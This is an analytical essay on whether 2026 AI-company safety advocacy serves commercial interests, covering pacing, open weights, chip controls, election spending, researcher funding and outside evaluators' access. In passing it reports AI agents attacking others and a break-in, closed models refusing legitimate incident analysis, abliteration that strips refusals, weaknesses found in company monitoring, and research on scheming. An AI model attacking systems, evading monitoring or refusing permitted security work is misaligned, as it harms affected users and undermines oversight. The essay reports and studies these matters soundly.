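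Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious". She told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that the companies had both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". The timing is only weak evidence for her suspicion. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month as the surge in Chinese models, so a company worried about either safety or prices would have spoken up that summer.

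Pacing is also an odd proposal for a company with rivals close behind. If open-weight developers didn't slow down too, closed developers working at half speed would lose a four-month lead in eight months. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be selling models no better than those their customers could download. Pacing makes commercial sense for them only if Chinese developers also slow down, and Amodei asks for chip controls and curbs on distillation for that purpose. Loke's suspicion is therefore more convincing about pacing combined with these restrictions than about pacing alone.

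Breakthrough Journal mentions another suspected motive, that AI companies want to slow a ruinously expensive race, but objects that such theories distract from the risks themselves. This motive fits Anthropic poorly in the short run, because the company would still owe its payments for computing during a pause.

Max von Thun, who directs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", but he worries that governments will let them "form a safety cartel". In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to produce less so that they can charge more. Suppose two AI developers each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months. If only one switches to yearly releases, its customers leave for the other. If both agree to switch, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better AI. Developers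 could agree to the same terms out of sincere concern for safety.

OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Developers need to warn each other quickly about dangerous flaws, but they can do that without sharing prices. Release dates are harder to leave out, because an agreement to slow development is partly an agreement about when to release models. Von Thun would prefer public authorities to set developers' duties, as in the EU's AI Act, and would add competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers.

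### The dispute over open-weight models

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). That week, the Trump administration was reportedly again considering a ban on Chinese models. The letter had 235 signers by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signers argued that open weights let a business run AI on its own machines, adapt it and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argued that open weights improve safety. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. The signers added that relying on a few closed models creates a few points at which everything can fail. They admitted in the letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks",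 because nobody can recall a model after its release.

The Hugging Face break-in gave the signers a good example. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack, so the company used open models on its own machines. The break-in also showed that a closed model can do harm before anyone outside its developer has used it.

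People can alter an open model's weights to remove its refusals and then share the result, which they call an "abliterated" model. Closed models mostly avoid this problem. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that abliteration adds no new abilities but lets the model answer questions it used to reject. Supporters say it helps security researchers, but Flick thinks the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit.

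Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Instead of a ban, he wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

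Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signers are more persuasive about hacking, where a defender can find a flaw and distribute a repair within days, but he is more persuasive about biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to make and deliver.

Compulsory testing could favor closed developers over open-weight ones, even if the same rules applied to both. Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen unless filters block the request. A closed developer might pass the test by showing that its filters work and that it monitors its users. An open-weight developer couldn't, because users can remove the filters. The open-weight model is more dangerous in this case, so the rule could well be right, but it would also remove Anthropic's open-weight competitors from the most capable part of the market.

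Companies that support open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signers of the letter, which supported open weights, sold a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, signed later, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI thus supported open weights in the same month that it warned Washington about them. The company has an open model of its own, and a spokesperson said that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness but did require a national framework.

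Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented widely available AI as protection against a handful of companies and governments controlling it. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blames the cost of building better models. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks open weights shift power towards whoever owns the most chips, and that well-designed rules could restrain frontier companies while leaving room for open models.

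As of October, neither company's warnings had led to a ban. The US government also hadn't put Chinese open-model developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Beijing may reduce the competition itself. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on some AI technologies and required companies to register such exports in the meantime, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

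### Five policies compared

If safety arguments were only a cover for profit, companies would support the rules that help them and oppose the rules that cost them money. The table compares their actual positions with this pattern.

| Policy | Who pays | Who gains commercially | Company positions | Would a purely self-interested firm do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Nvidia, AMD, overseas data centres, Chinese developers | American frontier developers | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI reportedly in favour; Nvidia against several bills | Yes, on both sides |
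| Licensing, or power to block a release | Every frontier developer, new ones most of all | Established developers | Anthropic in favour; Google DeepMind's chief executive open to binding rules later | Perhaps, if it trusted the regulator |
| Transparency laws with size thresholds | The largest developers | Smaller, exempt developers | Anthropic for stricter versions; OpenAI for a milder one in Massachusetts | It would prefer the milder one |
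| Limits on open-weight models | Open-weight developers and their users, Nvidia | Sellers of closed models | Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft against; OpenAI on both sides; Anthropic against a ban but for testing | A seller of closed models would want a ban |
| Industry-wide slowdown | Chip suppliers, customers, investors who expect fast growth | Developers that want to spend less; any rival left out of the agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour, with conditions | Only if it bound or slowed all close rivals |

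Chip controls are the easiest case for critics who say safety arguments serve AI companies. The Commerce Department's November rule applies to overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Data centres and exporters must also investigate their customers, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports. The rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Nvidia and its customers abroad must do most of the compliance work, while American AI developers get weaker competitors.

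Licensing is harder to explain by self-interest. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory outside audits for models above a compute threshold, with government power to block or reverse a release, according to Coin Insider. He published the proposal the same week that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic was in court against the administration that would have applied the rule, though an established company may like a rule that keeps newcomers out.

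The risk that companies will capture their regulator depends on who funds it and who sits on it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Amodei supports a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body can afford to hire experts who are too expensive for a government agency, but its largest members may expect some influence over its decisions.

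OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI later endorsed a version without either provision. OpenAI's choice is what we would expect from a large company that wants to prevent a tougher law, though OpenAI could also sincerely believe that such duties belong in federal law. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have cost it money and exposed it to lawsuits.

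### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and executives also funded campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a political funding network started in August 2025, wants light federal rules instead of differing state laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules and received $1 million from Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

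| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected when the totals appeared | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

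The biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and an opposing group spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he dropped the second donation after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In November, Brockman and Altman proposed industry-wide limits on AI. Brockman's donations are therefore some of the best evidence for people who doubt OpenAI's public position, although the money was his own and a person can consistently support federal rules and oppose state ones.

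Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network, in February and another $20 million in July. Public First Action may not use either donation to influence an election, but the donations can still increase its election spending, because it can use them for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. It had other large donors, since it had raised over $80 million by 30 June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

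Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as one industry's attempt to buy influence. It counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The complaint that so few people can spend such sums is reasonable, and both networks are enthusiastic about AI. But they spent about $23 million against each other over Bores, which is hard to reconcile with a coordinated effort.

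Direct lobbying costs much less. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though Nvidia used a different accounting method.

### What safety positions have cost

Anthropic's $40 million in donations is weak evidence of its sincerity about safety, because the company now takes in that much in about five hours. Its refusal to drop its limits on military use is much stronger evidence, because it put several billion dollars of revenue at risk and a company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

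Other disadvantages to the companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic warned investors of a backlash against its safety positions, and it gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview. Holding the model back also made the June model ban easier to defend, but it brought enormous publicity for the model's abilities, and a reputation for caution attracts employees and customers. OpenAI lost time to its rivals when it paused training in September, though it also had to stop its agents from attacking anyone else.

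These costs make it difficult to believe that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing, but the laws it wants may still be unfair to its competitors. A company can give up a Pentagon contract out of conviction and also propose a test that only large companies can afford.

### Sound arguments and bad rules

In 1986 the chemical company DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, which was a reason to check its argument. Scientists with no financial stake could confirm that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty that governments signed the next year helped stop the damage.

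Outsiders can check some of the AI companies' claims in the same way. The British institute's simulated attack gave independent evidence that Mythos Preview could break into a network. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger is much harder to check, because most of the relevant research happens inside the companies that want the time. A company's financial interest should count for more when its claims are this hard to check.

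A sincere company can also write a bad rule, because it tends to start from its own way of working. For example, a law might require developers to be able to withdraw any model within an hour of finding a dangerous fault. Anthropic could comply by switching off its servers. No open-weight developer could comply, even if its model were far too weak to hurt anyone, so the law would ban harmless open-weight models along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's staff might propose the law in good faith without noticing this problem, and legislators who relied on them for the draft might miss it too. A start-up that gives its weights away would notice the problem immediately if legislators consulted it.

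## What changed for safety researchers and their institutions

Outsiders who want to check a company's warnings about its own technology need researchers who understand the newest models. Most people with that knowledge work for the companies or need their permission to study the models. As governments and investors took more interest in AI safety, these researchers gained money, access and a much larger audience, but they also had more to lose by criticising the companies.

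### Jobs and pay

An investor who blogs as mhdempsey claims in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic employ most of the world's frontier safety researchers. He gives no count, and any count would depend on how safety research is defined. For example, an engineer who trains Claude to refuse requests for malware is doing safety work but also improving a product. The claim is still plausible, because the companies have the models, the computing power and the money.

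In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million in shares from each current or former employee with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Five people who sold the maximum would together have received as much as CAISI's budget for a year. The buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. At its public offering the company was worth about 24 times as much, though part of the increase came from new investment. Non-profits and government offices can't match this, so they have to attract people who value independence or are already rich.

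Some researchers have left companies and funders for independent groups. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier models. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, is now at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Researchers who make such moves know what to ask a company for, but they may have to judge the work of friends, and some may still own shares in a former employer.

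### A few donors and a very large promise

The field has long depended on a handful of donors. Open Philanthropy helped launch both CSET and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). The danger of relying on so few donors became obvious in November 2022, when FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund, which had promised money to AI safety projects.

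AI companies have become donors too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant for work on making AI systems do what people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the grant programme, which puts a government body between OpenAI and the researchers it funds.

Anthropic's public offering could bring in far more. Employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and the company promised to add three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion. The founders' pledge is worth $112 billion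 at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. Even a twentieth of the $76 billion in pledges and matching, spread over ten years, would give AI safety $380 million a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million in total.

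Charities will have to wait for most of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring, and some may then put those shares in funds that pay charities later. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

The pledges also give the recipients a conflict of interest. Suppose a long-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares to a research group and the company adds 30,000. The gift is worth $3.32 million at the offering price. If the group then publishes a finding about Claude that lowers the share price by 10%, the gift loses $332,000 in value before the group receives it. Once the group has sold the shares, the price no longer matters to it, but it may still hope for another gift from Anthropic employees. These incentives can affect what the group chooses to study even if nobody threatens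 it.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund within the company. The fund's stake can grow by two percentage points when the company's valuation passes certain levels, the first of them 50% above the offering price. Charities that hope for the fund's money therefore have reason to want Anthropic to grow, because growth would make the fund's shares more valuable and could also increase its stake.

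METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction (METR's *Why donate?*). It also takes no money from the companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models. The donation rule doesn't cover investors, and METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. That tie is much weaker than a gift of Anthropic shares would be, but it shows how hard it is to find rich people who care about AI safety and have no stake in AI.

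### What researchers work on

The British and American government institutes shifted their work towards cyberattacks and weapons and dropped bias as a subject. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the field followed, because that would require sorting several years of research by subject. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, provides a very small sample, with 14 items published between January and early November 2026. Three were about METR's own funding, security and handling of secrets. The other 11 dealt with the abilities of frontier models, misbehaviour by AI systems or companies' ability to control it. None had a title about biological weapons, fraud or bias.

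METR's list shows that a researcher can still find money to work on loss of control, which Lutnick left out of CAISI's priorities. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. However, METR specialises in loss of control, so its list can't represent the field.

Apollo Research still studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but it has looked for a new audience. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office that would explain what scheming means for government purchases and national security. It cited a large increase in interest from the US government.

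Researchers who study more ordinary harms, such as bad mental health advice or sexual images made without consent, are in a weaker position and often work without an invitation from the company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that they lacked legal protection, and that many kept quiet about flaws or told only one of the affected companies. An earlier open letter, announced in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, had asked companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. Young researchers choosing a subject will notice that a company may let METR work in its offices but could close the account of someone who tests its chatbot uninvited.

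### How evaluators got inside the companies

METR's access has grown gradually. Its predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2023, but said that to judge the model reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own retraining. METR later had to correct the impression that it officially oversaw AI companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes its statement that it had only piloted informal procedures with them and had no formal arrangements.

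In 2025 Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and interview key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its report (Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*).

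The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how an evaluator can lose some independence even when the developer has no veto. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they stood by their findings. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

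In September, Amodei and OpenAI promised editorial independence to evaluators placed inside their companies. Yet Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

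Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
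| 2 | More information | Evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Same as level 2 | METR |

At the two higher levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This protection is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing and that METR thinks it matters. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Its members also can't share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

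Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The six will probably miss a lot, but one METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks that spring. A more basic difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

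Other companies had done less. In mid-October OpenAI had only promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A week later METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood. They had serious access, but only to one system and for a limited time. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised in the White House accord to cooperate with outside auditors, but the accord doesn't describe how the reviews should work.

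In a post listed in its *Updates*, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to work inside AI companies, because tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument, although Apollo would benefit from more demand for such work. Apollo changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and raised money from venture capitalists (Apollo Research, 2026). It now sells tools for monitoring AI agents and has given priority to customers at the frontier of building or using them, so it may have to evaluate a company that it also wants as a customer. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who can put the mission first, but the other two directors can outvote that person.

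AVERI has tried a method that gives evaluators no inside access. It tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, which were encrypted. Special hardware let both sides confirm which program was running before they submitted the questions and weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and published no safety score. The method protects trade secrets well, but the public learned only that the test had taken place.

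### Foreign researchers

The export order of June 2026 would have required a foreign member of Anthropic's safety team, or a tester at the British institute, to get a licence before examining the fault in Fable 5 that reportedly prompted the order. The order lasted 18 days, so researchers probably lost little work. But a company that expects another such order has a reason to hire Americans for its most sensitive safety jobs, even when a foreigner is better qualified.

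Pressure on foreign employees continued in the autumn. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. In early October, authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Companies need protection from insiders, but citizenship is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A rule like the June order would have let Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, keep his access because he is a permanent resident of the United States, but it would have cut off the British institute's testers.

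Immigration law can also discourage foreign researchers from objecting. Someone on an H-1B work visa who resigns usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An American colleague who resigns in protest risks income and career, but not the right to stay in the country.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. The news site Vox then revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former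 employees from the promise. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it wouldn't enforce them.

That June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of the signatories withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body (Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*). Kokotajlo has kept working in the field since his refusal. He now runs the AI Futures Project and holds the mission seat on Apollo's board.

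Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had not worked on safety. His announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. In it he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Coxon's complaint differed from Leike's in that he objected to the race itself. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated his post, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this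 too big a gamble for a private company to take.

He also gave up his Anthropic shares because he left after four months, and employees had to stay six before any vested. The company did not threaten him. He still owns OpenAI shares, so he had a financial interest in one of the two companies he attacked.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic was seven weeks away from publishing its prospectus, and a senior employee of most companies would probably not agree with such an accusation at that point. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers could speak more freely than OpenAI's departing staff could in early 2024.

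Mills called Coxon a whistleblower, but whistleblower law might not have helped him because he had no crime to report. The signers of the 2024 letter, quoted by The Hill, said that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and Coxon trained models. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a broader federal law in 2025.

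### Whether researchers gained influence

Researchers have had some success inside the companies. OpenAI's employees persuaded Brockman to drop a $25 million political donation. Amodei signed the July letter on pacing, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). His signature gave the request more weight but also meant Anthropic's staff weren't defying their chief executive by signing. METR now sees far more of Anthropic's work than it could have demanded by law.

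The investor mhdempsey, writing soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, thought this influence would disappear. He argued that researchers can impose conditions on a company only while they are hard to replace, and that AI will soon do enough of their work to make replacing them easier. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had just signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, but the government punished Anthropic anyway, and OpenAI got the contract. He expected public shareholders to reduce researchers' influence further, and thought researchers had about twelve months to build safety into contracts, certification and insurance.

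He has identified a weakness in the researchers' position, though his deadline looks too precise and companies have given outsiders more access since he wrote. The companies gave up little in the donation and the METR arrangement, and neither delayed a model. Researchers who wanted to stop a release would still have to persuade the executives who planned it, or resign as Coxon did.

Fewer safety researchers may stay or keep quiet for financial reasons after next spring, when many of Anthropic's employees will be free to sell most of their shares. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to leave, and won't lose that money if the share price falls after a public warning.
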